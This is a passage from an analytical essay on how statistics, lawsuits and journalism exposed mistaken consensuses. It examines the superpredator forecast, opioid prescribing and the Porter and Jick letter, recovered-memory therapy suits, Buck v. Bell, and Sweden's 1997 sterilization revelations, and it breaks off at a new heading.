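The superpredator forecast is the best example for this view. It began with a real increase in violence between 1985 and 1993, when the rate at which Americans aged fourteen to seventeen committed homicide rose from about 10 to about 30 per 100,000. These figures come from *Brief of Jeffrey Fagan et al. as Amici Curiae* (Fagan, Baskin and colleagues, 2012), which 46 academics submitted to the Supreme Court.

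In *The Coming of the Super-Predators* (1995), John DiIulio, then a political scientist at Princeton, predicted that crime would get worse. He relied on a study of about 10,000 boys born in 1945 who had grown up in Philadelphia. Six percent of them had committed five or more offences by their eighteenth birthday, and they accounted for more than half of the cohort's serious crimes. DiIulio expected the country to have 500,000 more boys aged fourteen to seventeen by 2000. He applied the same six percent to them and predicted at least 30,000 more "murderers, rapists, and muggers".

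The more famous figure comes from DiIulio's *My Black Crime Problem, and Ours* (1996). By 2010, he wrote, the United States would have about 4.5 million more males under eighteen than in 1990, and about 6 percent of young males turned out to be career criminals. This gave

0.06 × 4,500,000 = 270,000

additional "young predators". He thought that as many as half of the superpredators could be black.

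Franklin Zimring, a law professor at Berkeley, took the calculation apart in August 1996, in the Los Angeles Times article *Crying Wolf Over Teen Demons*. If 6 percent of boys were superpredators, the rule had to apply to boys who were already alive. There were about 32 million of them, and

0.06 × 32,000,000 = 1,920,000.

By the same calculation, the country already had 1.9 million superpredators, almost twice the number of children referred to juvenile courts in the previous year, so another 270,000 would be a small increase. The extra 4.5 million males also included babies. Some 93 percent of juvenile arrests for violence involved children over thirteen, but more of the predicted superpredators would be under six in 2010 than over thirteen.

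Zimring also objected to the 6 percent. The Philadelphia researchers had included every boy with five or more police contacts for any reason, and many of these boys had not been violent. In studies of smaller cities, the boys with the most police contacts had committed almost no life-threatening violence.

The objection about babies doesn't apply to the earlier forecast of 30,000, which counts only teenagers. But a fixed share of a growing population grows only as fast as the population does, which on Zimring's figures means about 14 percent by 2010. That increase would have been unwelcome but not catastrophic. To predict a catastrophe, DiIulio also had to assume that each generation of chronic offenders was about three times as dangerous as the one before. He called this finding well replicated, but his example compared just two groups of Philadelphia boys, born in 1945 and 1958. Three more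 generations of tripling would have made offenders 27 times as dangerous, which should have raised doubts about the assumption.

So people could have seen before 2010 that the forecast was unsound. Zimring complained that they had not given the numbers "even five minutes of scrutiny".

### What the crime figures showed

Juvenile arrests for murder were already falling when DiIulio's first article appeared in November 1995, as The Marshall Project's *Superpredator* (2020) points out. By 2000 they had fallen by two-thirds, and the homicide rate for fourteen- to seventeen-year-olds was about 9.5 per 100,000, slightly below its 1985 level.

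Other forecasts did no better. Education Week's *Author Says Fear Of Youth Crime Outstrips the Facts* (1999) describes a 1995 projection that police would arrest 261,000 teenagers for violent crimes in 2010. They arrested about 72,890, according to Open Minds' *Youth Violent Crime Arrests Down 56% Between 2010 & 2020* (2022). That count excludes rape, but including it would narrow the gap very little. The juvenile arrest rate for violent crime fell from 976 per 100,000 in 1994 to 242 in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). DiIulio also estimated that the country would need to lock up at least 150,000 juveniles. The number in juvenile facilities fell from a peak of 108,802 to 29,314 in 2023, according to The Sentencing Project's *Youth Justice by the Numbers* (2025).

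The figures also contradict the forecasters' reasoning that more teenagers would mean more crime. Fagan and colleagues note that juvenile crime rose between 1987 and 1994, when the juvenile population was growing slowly, and fell between 1994 and 1997, when it was growing quickly.

Zimring had anticipated that believers in superpredators could claim to be right whether crime rose or fell, because they could credit any fall to their tough policies. Fagan and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing states. Between 1997 and 2007 Texas locked up many more juveniles and California fewer, yet juvenile crime rates in the two states were remarkably similar. States with many juveniles serving life without parole saw no earlier or steeper fall in homicide than states with few or none. Their brief also cites a study of a 1978 New York law that sent children as young as thirteen to adult courts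 for murder, and fourteen-year-olds for other violent crimes. The researchers used thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds in Philadelphia as one comparison group and found that the law had no effect on serious juvenile crime.

States differ in too many ways for such comparisons to be as good as an experiment. But if harsh laws had prevented youth violence from doubling, the states with the harshest laws should have shown some sign of it. The reasons crime fell are much less clear. DiIulio's 2010 essay *Rethinking Crime—Again* cites estimates of how much five factors, including imprisonment, contributed to the general decline in crime. The upper limits of those estimates add up to 115 percent of the decline.

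### DiIulio's retreat and the laws that remained

DiIulio's change of mind fits the statistical view only loosely. In Becker's *As Ex-Theorist on Young 'Superpredators,' Bush Aide Has Regrets* (2001), he told the New York Times that he had an epiphany at Mass on Palm Sunday in 1996 and resolved to work on preventing crime. Most of the figures were not yet available then, and that July he was still warning about superpredators in the Wall Street Journal. By 2001 he was saying "Thank God we were wrong", though he maintained that his data had been correct. He later told Retro Report, a documentary news organization, that the predictions were off by a factor of four, because youth violence had halved instead of doubling.

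The criminologist James Alan Fox had warned of a coming "bloodbath". In *Crime forecasting and the disappearing juvenile crime wave* (2024), he accepts that his forecast was wrong and explains why he has declined to apologize for any effect it had on the punishment of young offenders.

Government researchers rejected the superpredator prediction fairly quickly. In *Challenging the Myths* (2000), a Justice Department bulletin, Snyder and Sickmund concluded that the latest data did not support the prediction of a new kind of violent youth. *Youth Violence* (2001), the Surgeon General's report, lists the superpredator as a myth. It attributes the deadliness of youth violence in the early 1990s to guns, and it warns that young people tried in adult courts reoffend more than those who stay in juvenile courts. If the signal became available in 1996, when national newspapers reported that juvenile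 crime had begun to drop, officials recognized it within about five years.

Acting on it took much longer. Between 1992 and 1997, 45 states made it easier to try juveniles as adults. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Report Advancing "Super-Predator" Myth Leads to Harsh, Racially Biased Sentencing* blames such laws on panic over the forecast. The dates suggest a smaller role, since 48 states had changed their laws on serious juvenile crime between 1992 and 1995, mostly before the term "super-predator" was in use. Rising crime had already prompted the legislation, and the forecast added to the pressure for it. DiIulio was therefore partly right when he told Becker that he was not responsible for teenagers going to prison.

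The academics submitted their 2012 brief in *Miller v. Alabama*, which the Supreme Court heard together with a case from Arkansas. Each case concerned a boy who was fourteen at the time of a killing and received a mandatory sentence of life without parole. DiIulio and Fox signed the brief alongside Zimring, although DiIulio told Retro Report that he found its arguments a bit one-sided. The Court ruled such mandatory sentences unconstitutional for juveniles and later extended the ruling to more than 2,000 people already serving them.

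According to *Homicide and Criminal Maturity of Juvenile Offenders*, the Court based this result mainly on its own earlier decisions and on evidence that adolescents have immature judgment and a greater capacity to change. At most, the crime statistics removed the objection that leniency would bring a crime wave.

The ruling still allowed judges to choose life without parole in individual cases, and it did not change the laws on trying juveniles as adults. States were still arguing over those laws thirty years after the forecast. R Street Institute's *The Juvenile Justice Vibe Shift* (2026) reports that Maryland raised to 16 the age at which prosecutors can automatically charge most teenagers as adults, and that within weeks Mississippi lowered its age to 13 for some offences. In New Jersey, 81 percent of voters wanted a judge to have the final say on whether to prosecute a child as an adult,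 according to Human Rights Watch's *81 Percent of New Jersey Voters Support Giving Judges Final Say* (2026).

### Opioids and a five-sentence letter

In the opioid case, a statistic helped create the mistaken consensus. In January 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who worked on a drug-monitoring programme in Boston. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among those 11,882, they found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

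The count may well have been accurate, but it covered only addiction that staff noticed while patients were in hospital, where nurses handed out the drugs and most patients soon went home. It could not be used to predict what would happen to people who took home a bottle of pills each month for back pain.

In 2017 Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues reported that the letter had been cited 608 times, while other letters that the journal printed at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. In 439 cases (72 percent), the citing authors presented the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and in 491 (81 percent) they did not mention that the patients in the letter had been in hospital. Citations increased considerably after the slow-release painkiller OxyContin came onto the market in the mid-1990s. Company documents that emerged in lawsuits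 later showed how manufacturers promoted the same reassurance. But the letter could mislead doctors without anyone hiding anything. It was only five sentences long, so a doctor could easily have checked the claim, yet for decades hardly any of the authors who cited it warned that it did not apply to their patients.

Death certificates provided evidence against the consensus fairly early. Between 1999 and 2002, the number listing opioid painkillers rose by 91 percent to 5,528, more than the number listing either heroin or cocaine. Leonard Paulozzi and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published these figures in 2006. Washington State issued guidance on doses in 2007, after officials noticed overdose deaths among injured workers covered by the state's own insurance scheme. Elsewhere, prescribing kept rising until about 2012. The CDC called the deaths an epidemic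 in 2011 and issued national guidance for chronic pain in March 2016, advising doctors to try other treatments first and to keep doses low.

The national guideline came fourteen years after the deaths of 2002 and ten years after publication. In the meantime, more than 100,000 Americans died of overdoses involving these painkillers.

One reason for the delay is that death counts could not show what share of patients became addicted, and death certificates seldom record whose prescription the pills came from. Defenders of liberal prescribing could therefore say that the dead were mostly drug abusers and that genuine patients were safe. A 2015 review estimated that 8 to 12 percent of patients taking opioids for chronic pain were addicted, a few hundred times the rate readers had taken from Porter and Jick.

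The correction also harmed some patients, because some doctors treated the 2016 guideline's cautions about dose as strict limits and cut off people who had taken opioids for years. The CDC's 2022 revision gave doctors more latitude. Total opioid deaths kept rising after prescriptions fell, because illicit fentanyl had replaced pills, so anyone who judged the new policy by total deaths alone would have thought it had failed.

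### When a count can settle the matter

The superpredator forecast was unusually easy to refute. DiIulio had predicted a specific number by a specific date. Police forces were already counting arrests for unrelated reasons, and arrests were a close measure of the violent crime he feared. Researchers could also compare states with different laws. Few mistaken consensuses meet all of these conditions.

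Often nobody collects the figures, or nobody publishes them. The federal government stopped publishing arrest rates by age, sex and race after 2020, and the Council on Criminal Justice had to reconstruct them from other data. The national survey of crime victims does not interview children under twelve and largely misses people in jails and homeless shelters, as DiIulio notes in his 2010 essay. When officials changed the survey's method in the early 1990s, their estimate of violent crimes in 1992 rose from 6.6 million to 10.3 million. Around 2010, about a quarter of death certificates for drug overdoses did not name a specific drug.

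People may also measure the wrong outcome. DiIulio's 6 percent figure was based on police contacts, but he read it as a count of predators. Hospitals in the 1990s began asking patients to rate their pain. The ratings measured whether the pills were working that day, but not whether the patient could stop taking them. Lobotomists made a similar mistake by counting discharges.

Even a good outcome measure needs a comparison. Patients on opioids often reported less pain, but they might have improved anyway, because pain varies and people tend to seek treatment when it is at its worst. Doctors had been prescribing opioids freely for two decades by 2018, when the first randomized trial to compare them with other painkillers over a full year appeared. Among its 240 patients, all with chronic back, hip or knee pain, those given opioids functioned no better than those given other painkillers.

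Finally, a determined believer can explain away almost any figure. In 1989 two pain specialists proposed the term "pseudoaddiction" for patients who seemed addicted but, in their view, were only desperate for better pain relief. The idea may be right about some patients, but as a general rule it turned signs of addiction into reasons to prescribe more opioids. No count of addicted patients could have refuted a doctor who applied it consistently. Zimring had made the same complaint about the crime alarmists.

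Measures collected honestly can also conflict. The Surgeon General's 2001 report listed as myths both the superpredator and the idea that youth violence was over. Arrests and reports from victims had fallen sharply since 1993, but young people's own confidential reports of some violent acts had not. Lantz and Knapp (2024), in *Trends in Juvenile Offending*, found that total offending by juveniles fell by 14 percent between 2016 and 2022 in the areas they studied, while homicides by juveniles rose by 65 percent, from 315 to 521. People could quote the study accurately either to raise alarm or to calm it. Alarm returned in the summer of 2026, when news reports described a youth crime wave and officials responded with emergency curfew zones and mass arrests, according to R Street Institute's *The Juvenile Offender in the Headlines* (2026).

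### Harm that nobody counts

Critics of the statistical view can accept all this and still say that it misses the worst cases, in which the figures are accurate and the practice does what its defenders promised. In 1929 the eugenicists E. S. Gosney and Paul Popenoe published a survey of some 6,000 sterilizations in California and reported few deaths and many contented patients. Doris Buck's operation was a success by such measures, since she recovered and had no children. Nobody's tables recorded the absence of the children she had hoped for as a loss, and eugenicists considered it the benefit of the operation.

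Arithmetic did expose a weakness in eugenics, as early as 1917. Many eugenicists believed that "feeble-mindedness" came from a single recessive gene, so that only people with two copies of it were affected. The British geneticist R. C. Punnett worked out what sterilization could achieve if they were right. Suppose that 1 percent of people are affected. Then one in ten copies of the gene is the harmful version, because 0.1² = 0.01. If no affected person ever has children, the share of people affected after *n* generations is

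(0.1 / (1 + 0.1*n*))².

If everyone with a recessive condition were sterilized, its frequency would take 90 generations, or more than two thousand years, to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The decline is slow because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilized.

The calculation did not stop the sterilization laws. In 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out that the same formula gives a drop of about 17 percent in the first generation, which he considered well worth having. Punnett, who was sympathetic to eugenics, thought the solution was to find a way to identify carriers. Both men calculated correctly, but their calculations left out the interests of the people who would be sterilized. Someone who opposes sterilization only because it works slowly has no reason to oppose a faster method.

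The same problem affects the refutation of the superpredator theory. If juvenile crime had doubled, fourteen-year-olds would have been no more mature, and the Supreme Court's reasons for its decision in *Miller* would have been just as good. But opponents of harsh sentences who relied only on the falling crime rate would have had no argument left.

Defenders of statistics can reasonably propose counting more kinds of harm once somebody has recognized them, but statisticians are rarely the first to recognize a harm. For example, surveys of sexual harassment began in the mid-1970s, after Carmita Wood and the women she met at Cornell had named it.

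## The view that courts expose the error

Those who credit courts with exposing mistaken consensuses point out that no other institution can do everything a court can to powerful people against their will. A judge has to rule on a properly filed claim, whoever brings it, while an official who receives a complaint can ignore it. Each side can demand documents from the other, so the evidence isn't limited to what somebody is willing to share, as a statistician's figures are. Witnesses answer questions under oath from a lawyer who wants to show that they are wrong.

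In 1917 George Mallory, a Virginia man who earned $75 a month, wrote to Albert Priddy, the superintendent of the institution where Carrie Buck would later live. Priddy had sterilized Mallory's wife, Willie, and was still holding one of his daughters. "I am a humanbeen as well as you are," Mallory wrote. Priddy replied that he would have him arrested if he wrote again. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reports that the family filed for habeas corpus, which forces a custodian to justify holding someone, and got the daughter out before anyone sterilized her. Willie Mallory sued Priddy for damages. The jury accepted his defence that he had operated to treat a disease, but the judge warned him not to sterilize anyone else until the law changed. Another superintendent recalled that the suit had frightened all his colleagues in the state into stopping sterilizations. Priddy continued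 more cautiously, and gave "pelvic disease" as the reason for each operation.

### Discovery and secrecy

An American civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint. If the judge finds that the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, the case moves on to discovery. Each side can then demand documents, question witnesses before trial in depositions, and use subpoenas to order people outside the lawsuit to produce evidence. The requests can cover anything relevant that isn't privileged, such as a lawyer's advice, provided the burden is proportionate to what is at stake.

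Because discovery intrudes into private affairs, a judge can issue a protective order, which forbids the people who receive the material to use it outside the lawsuit. Whoever wants the order is supposed to show "good cause", meaning a specific harm that disclosure would do. In practice, the two sides often agree on a blanket order that lets each mark its own papers confidential, and the judge signs it. Plaintiffs seldom object, since they get the documents sooner that way. Once someone files a document with the court, for example to support a motion, the public is presumed to have a right to read it, and a judge needs a compelling reason to seal it. Trials are normally open to everyone.

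But only about one in a hundred federal civil suits reaches trial. Many of the others end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays and the plaintiff drops the case. The terms may also require the plaintiff to keep quiet and to return or destroy the documents, so the people who might be harmed next learn nothing from the case. Such terms can suit both sides, because the plaintiff gets money without the risk of losing and the defendant avoids publicity.

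West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in 2001 over how it had marketed the drug. Purdue settled for $10 million in 2004, shortly before the trial, and the evidence stayed under seal. Opioid prescribing kept rising for another eight years. Kentucky settled a similar suit for $24 million in 2015. The sealed file in the Kentucky case included a deposition by Richard Sackler, a former president of the company, which the public could not read until reporters obtained a copy in 2019.

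### The pill data

By 2019 about 1,300 cities, counties and Native American tribes were suing the companies that made, distributed and sold prescription opioids. Dan Polster, a federal judge in Ohio, was handling their cases together. Each plaintiff had to show which companies' pills had ended up in its area. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had this information in a database called ARCOS, because manufacturers and distributors must report their shipments of controlled drugs to the agency, including the buyer, date and number of doses.

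The plaintiffs subpoenaed the data. The DEA resisted, but Polster ordered it to hand over the figures for 2006 to 2014, first for six states and then for the whole country. His protective order allowed the plaintiffs to use the figures only for the lawsuit and law enforcement. The plaintiffs used the data to identify companies they had not known about and drop others they had sued by mistake.

The Washington Post and HD Media, which owned the Charleston Gazette-Mail in West Virginia, also wanted the data. They weren't parties to the lawsuit, so they had no right to discovery. But many of the plaintiffs were county governments, and state laws let anyone request a county's records. HD Media requested the data from a county in West Virginia, and the Post from two in Ohio. The DEA and the drug companies objected, Polster refused the requests, and the news companies appealed.

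In June 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, ruled for the newspapers by two votes to one. The majority found that nobody had shown good cause for keeping all the data secret permanently. Judge Polster had dismissed the DEA's warnings about harm to investigations and to competition when he ordered it to give the plaintiffs the data, partly because the figures were more than three years old. But he accepted the same warnings when the newspapers asked for the figures. The majority called this "bizarre" and suspected that he was using the threat of publicity to push the companies to settle, which would have been an improper reason. At a hearing he had said, "Nothing is going to be revealed to the media unless there's a trial", and added that he hoped there would be no trials.

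The judges could also consider an earlier release of some of the data. In 2016 West Virginia's attorney general had given HD Media several years of the state's figures, and neither the DEA nor the companies could point to any harm from their publication. The reporting had won a Pulitzer Prize and led to a congressional investigation. The court therefore threw out the protective order. It told Polster that he could still withhold particular entries connected with ongoing investigations, but could not ban disclosure altogether or make the counties destroy the data afterwards.

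Judge Ralph Guy, who dissented, thought Polster had been consistent. Plaintiffs have a legal right to relevant evidence even if disclosure carries some risk, and the protective order had kept that risk small. The two newspapers had no such right, and they could have asked the DEA directly under the federal Freedom of Information Act. His opinion points to a drawback of openness, which is that companies will fight every request if they expect newspapers to get whatever they disclose, and plaintiffs will wait longer for evidence. This argument is weaker for ARCOS because the law already required companies to report their shipments.

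The Post published the data the following month. Companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, according to WVU Law's *Professors McGinley and Weise fought to disclose federal opioid data* (2019), or about 36 a year for every person in the country. Six companies had distributed 75 percent of them. As in the earlier West Virginia release, the local figures were the most damning. One pharmacy in a town of 406 people had received nearly 13 million doses in seven years, or about 32,000 per resident. The DEA's published reports gave only the total weight of each drug for much larger areas, so nobody could have identified that pharmacy from them.

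However, the DEA, the responsible agency, had held these shipment figures all along. The lawsuit made them public seven years after prescribing had peaked.

### What the company files contained

The appeals court also told Polster to reconsider every document he had let the parties file under seal. The exhibits released as a result include emails and reports about how distributors evaded the rules for catching suspicious orders, according to the *Washington Post Opioid Collection* of the UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Documents Archive. The exhibits are now in the archive, a free online library that the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University run. It holds millions of emails, sales reports, training slides and depositions. Many of them became public because states made disclosure a condition of settling, and settlement money helps pay for the archive. So a settlement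 can also open a company's files if the plaintiff insists on it, which a state attorney general has more reason to do than an injured patient with medical bills.

For *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (2024), Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues used the archive to trace how companies had made liberal prescribing look scientific. They chose five claims they considered inaccurate, including that opioids are rarely addictive when a doctor prescribes them for pain and that no dose is too high. They identified 15 journal articles that supporters had cited for these claims, searched the archive for each title and sorted the 3,666 documents they found by type.

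One of the 15 articles was Porter and Jick's letter about hospital patients. In 1998 Purdue gave its sales staff a template for answering doctors who worried about addiction, which cited the letter but misstated how long the patients had taken the drugs. Another article introduced "pseudoaddiction" on the basis of a single patient. By 2014 an organization of clinicians who treat homeless people was advising its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing addiction. Several people who wrote the articles had at some point worked for opioid companies or taken grants from them, and not all had disclosed it.

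The documents include textbooks, other journal articles and testimony from the lawsuits themselves, so 3,666 is not a count of the times companies misused science. Two of the researchers had been paid experts for plaintiffs, according to ScienceBlog's *Study Details Misuse of Scientific Publications by Opioid Industry*. The study also could not measure whether any document changed what a doctor prescribed. Still, the template shows a manufacturer training its staff to repeat a misleading claim, whereas authors who cited Porter and Jick may only have been careless.

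### Suits over recovered memories

In the 1980s and early 1990s, some therapists encouraged adult patients to recover supposedly repressed memories of childhood abuse. Many of the satanic stories in the Goodman survey came from such patients. Courts at first made matters worse. In 1990 a California jury convicted George Franklin of murdering a child in 1969, mainly because his daughter said she had recovered a memory of seeing it. He spent more than five years in custody before a federal judge overturned the verdict. In one of the day-care cases, a New Jersey jury convicted Kelly Michaels in 1988, and she served five years before an appeals court reversed her conviction. Cross-examination is good at catching liars, but it is less likely to expose a false memory that the witness sincerely believes.

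Patients who concluded that their memories were false began to sue their therapists. *Standards for Informed Consent in Recovered Memory Therapy* (Cannell, Hudson and Pope, 2001) reports that psychotherapists had been almost immune from malpractice suits before the 1990s. In 1995 a Minnesota jury awarded a woman nearly $2.7 million against her psychiatrist, and a second patient won $2.5 million from the same psychiatrist a few months later. Patients accused therapists of implanting memories and of failing to warn them of the risk. The failure to warn was easier to prove, because the jury didn't have to decide what had happened in the patient's childhood. Sometimes there was also physical evidence. A therapist led the daughter of a Missouri family to remember bearing her father's child. A medical examination showed that she was a virgin, and the family received $1 million.

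Psychiatric News' *Texas Jury Awards Largest Amount Ever to Patient in Recovered-Memories Case* reports on Lynn Carl, who entered a Houston hospital in 1991 and came to believe she had taken part in torture and cannibalism for a satanic cult. She lost her marriage and custody of her two children, but later regained both. She alleged her therapists had kept her in hospital to collect just over $1 million from her insurer. In August 1997, after more than a dozen other defendants had settled, a jury awarded her $5.8 million. The article links the growing number of suits over psychotherapy to rises in psychiatrists' insurance premiums.

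Christopher Barden, a psychologist and lawyer who worked on many of these cases, thinks they ended the therapy. In *Reforming Mental Health Care* (Barden 2014), he writes that the industry had collapsed by the end of 1997, soon after a family accepted a $10.6 million settlement over treatment by the Chicago psychiatrist Bennett Braun. He was answering the historian Richard Noll, who had written that the craze ended after 1994 as incomprehensibly as it had begun.

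Barden has an obvious interest in the answer, and the dates do not settle it. If the decline began in 1994, it came before the first large verdict. But the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds No Proof of Child Abuse by Satanists* reported that year that patients and parents were already suing, and therapists may have reacted to the threat alone. Memory researchers were also publishing evidence against the therapy, and professional organizations were issuing warnings. The lawsuits probably sped up a change that the research had made likely. They did not end the therapy entirely, since a treatment centre in St. Louis was facing four malpractice suits over recovered memories some two decades later. Pacific Standard's *Since We Last Spoke* reported that two of them ended on undisclosed terms.

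Settlements are also poor evidence of who was right. According to the Cult Education Institute's *Recovered-memory lawsuit is settled out of court*, one therapist had only $200,000 of insurance cover and said her insurer settled because a trial might have cost more. Psychiatric Times' *Recovered Memory Lawsuit Sparks Litigation* reports that Braun sued his own lawyers and insurers for settling a case he considered "totally defensible". An insurer that wants to avoid large payouts will discourage a treatment that attracts lawsuits, whether or not the treatment is harmful. The evidence suggests that recovered-memory therapy was harmful, but the same pressure could drive out a sound practice that juries dislike.

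### Carrie Buck's lawyer

American courts' early record on sterilization was fairly good. Between 1913 and 1918 litigants challenged twelve state laws, and judges struck down seven (Nelson, Davis and Atkins, 2017, *Reporting and Reparations*). One case with a real defence was *Osborn v. Thomson*, which the New York Supreme Court decided in 1918. A state board had chosen to sterilize Frank Osborn. A doctor on the board testified that the board had examined Osborn somewhat superficially, that he himself had never performed the operation, and that the operation would do Osborn no good. The court struck the law down.

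In many of these rulings, the courts did not object to eugenics itself. They struck down New York's law and several others for treating people in institutions unequally, because the laws applied only to them. Michigan's highest court rejected a law on narrow grounds in 1918 and accepted a new one in 1925, according to *Haynes v Lapeer Circuit Judge* (2009), an article in the Michigan Bar Journal. Legislators elsewhere also used the rulings as a guide to drafting better laws. Twelve states passed sterilization laws between 1923 and 1925 with added safeguards, such as a right to a jury trial.

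Virginia's 1924 law came out of this process. Priddy, still worried about lawsuits after the Mallory case, asked his friend Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, to draft it. Strode studied the laws that courts had rejected, and his draft gave patients a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal. He then advised the institution's board not to sterilize anyone until the courts had approved the law. The board picked eighteen-year-old Carrie Buck for the test case.

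Her guardian hired Irving Whitehead to represent her, and the institution paid his fees. Lombardo discovered from private letters and the board's minutes that Whitehead was Strode's boyhood friend and had sat on that board, where he had approved Priddy's requests to sterilize patients. The institution had recently named a building partly after him.

At the trial in November 1924, Strode's witnesses testified that Buck, her mother and her baby were all mentally defective. Most had never met Buck or would not give an opinion about her mind. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office sent a written analysis without examining her. Whitehead called no witnesses. He could have produced school records showing that Buck had reached the sixth grade and that a teacher had rated her "very good" in conduct and lessons. He could have questioned the foster parents who had sent her away when she became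 pregnant. Buck later said that their nephew had raped her. After Whitehead lost in Virginia's highest court, he and Strode appeared together before the board, Buck's opponent, and reported that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927 by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Buck's daughter, the third generation, made her school's honour roll four years later. After the ruling caused an outcry, Whitehead petitioned for a rehearing and argued for the first time that many doctors and sociologists rejected the science behind the law.

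An honest lawyer might have lost too, since Holmes and Chief Justice William Howard Taft both sympathized with eugenics, but he would have left a record that later judges and reporters could use. Hearings, appeals and cross-examination expose errors only if somebody wants to find them, and the record in this case contained almost nothing against the law. That record carried more weight than a eugenicist's pamphlet because the law appeared to have survived a challenge.

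Twenty states passed sterilization laws in the ten years after the ruling, most of them closely modelled on Virginia's. During the 1930s doctors sterilized more than 2,000 people in institutions each year, three times the rate of the early 1920s. The ruling does not explain all of this, because states had been passing new laws before 1927 and officials in the Depression wanted to cut the cost of institutions. But it removed the fear of lawsuits that had held the superintendents back.

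### Whether courts lead or follow

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues that courts can almost never bring about major social change on their own. Judges can act only on claims that fit existing rights. They rarely depart far from the views of the politicians who appoint them, and they have no money or police to enforce their decisions. His main example is school segregation, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1954. In the 1963–64 school year, 1.2 percent of black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allowed the government to withhold money from segregated schools, and by 1972–73 the figure was about 91 percent.

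Opioids fit his argument well. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty in federal court to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction, and the company and three executives paid more than $600 million. Opioid prescribing rose for another five years and fell only as states, medical boards and eventually the CDC pressed doctors to prescribe less.

Rosenberg allows that a ruling can have large effects, for example when officials already want to act and can use it as cover, or when a market will carry it out. *Buck v. Bell* gave cover to superintendents who already wanted to sterilize their patients. In the recovered-memory suits, insurers had money at stake and did not need a court order to change anything. Both cases support Rosenberg's view that a ruling's effect depends mostly on who is ready to act on it. A ruling can correct an error or spread one, depending on what those people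 want.

Michael McCann, another political scientist, replied in *Rights at Work* (1994) that Rosenberg looks for the effects of lawsuits in the wrong place. McCann studied the campaign to pay women as much as men whose jobs were different but of comparable value. Judges mostly rejected the idea, but unions used the suits to recruit members, attract reporters and put pressure on employers. In Washington State, workers won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, and the state still agreed to raises worth more than $100 million. Willie Mallory's suit had a similar effect on a smaller scale: she lost, but the suit frightened the superintendents. McCann's point shows that a lawsuit can help correct a moral error even when the judges get it wrong, but it doesn't support the claim that judges recognize such errors early.

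The Supreme Court's retreat from sterilization was late and narrow. Oklahoma had ordered the sterilization of Jack Skinner, who had been convicted twice of armed robbery and once of stealing chickens. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Court struck down the state's law because it covered thieves but exempted embezzlers. The opinion mentions doubts about whether criminal traits are hereditary, but the justices did not rule on them. By then scientists had been criticizing eugenics for years, and sterilizations were declining as the war began. Virginia continued until 1972, after sterilizing more than 8,300 people under the law that Strode wrote. The Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Elaine Riddick, whom North Carolina had sterilized at fourteen, lost her case before a jury.

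## The view that journalism exposes the error

About thirty years before most people in North Carolina knew, Elaine Riddick knew that the state had sterilized her. She told doctors, lawyers and a jury, but the state admitted nothing. People who credit journalism with exposing mistaken consensuses think her position was typical. They argue that the evidence usually exists already, in an archive, a doctoral thesis or a rejected complaint, but the people who have it cannot make anyone respond. A newspaper turns it into common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. A minister can ignore a letter from one elderly woman, but once half the country has read her story, voters will notice if the minister doesn't answer.

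### Sweden in August 1997

Sweden replaced its sterilization law in 1975. *En genomgång av 1997 års tvångssteriliseringsdebatt i svensk dagspress* (Liljeborg, 2009), a review of the 1997 newspaper debate on forced sterilization, quotes a writer who gives much of the credit to Karl Grunewald, the official responsible for the care of people with intellectual disabilities. In 1970 Grunewald attacked the old law after studying how officials applied it. He found that most of the people they classed as mentally deficient had no such disability, and that officials got around the consent requirement. The new law ended compulsory sterilization but did nothing for people who had already been sterilized.

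By early 1997 several people held parts of the story of Sweden's sterilizations. The historian Gunnar Broberg had co-written a book that counted the operations, but only an American publisher had brought it out. Maija Runcis, a doctoral student in Stockholm, had spent years reading the medical board's closed files. Bosse Lindquist had made a radio documentary in 1990, which most people ignored. And in 1996 the state had refused to compensate Maria Nordin, then about seventy, and told her that nobody had made a formal error. Nordin had been a very shy child who did badly at school because she had no suitable glasses. Officials put her in a special school that was really an institution, and she had to agree to sterilization to get out.

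Maciej Zaremba, a reporter for Sweden's most influential daily, Dagens Nyheter, came across Broberg's book that spring and met Runcis for coffee. *The Man Who Told the Secret* (Gallagher, 1998) quotes him as saying that Runcis's head was "so full of dynamite" and that she didn't even know it. Most of the patients had consented on paper, but the files showed that officials had obtained many of the signatures by means such as threatening to take away a woman's children or benefits.

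Zaremba's two articles appeared on 20 and 21 August 1997. Within a week the government had promised an inquiry, and hundreds of foreign journalists had contacted the newspaper. Margot Wallström, the minister whose department had refused compensation the year before, called the sterilizations barbaric. *Thousands of women sterilised in Sweden without consent* (Armstrong, 1997) reported that a committee would ask why the practice had continued after the horrors of Nazi Germany became known. The state eventually paid 175,000 kronor each to just under 2,000 people. The inquiry estimated that about 21,000 had been eligible, but many of them had presumably died, since most of the coerced operations had taken place decades earlier.

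This is very good evidence for the journalistic view. Neither the facts of Nordin's case nor the law changed between 1996 and 1997. The ministry changed its position because millions of people had by then read about cases like hers.

### Whether it was news

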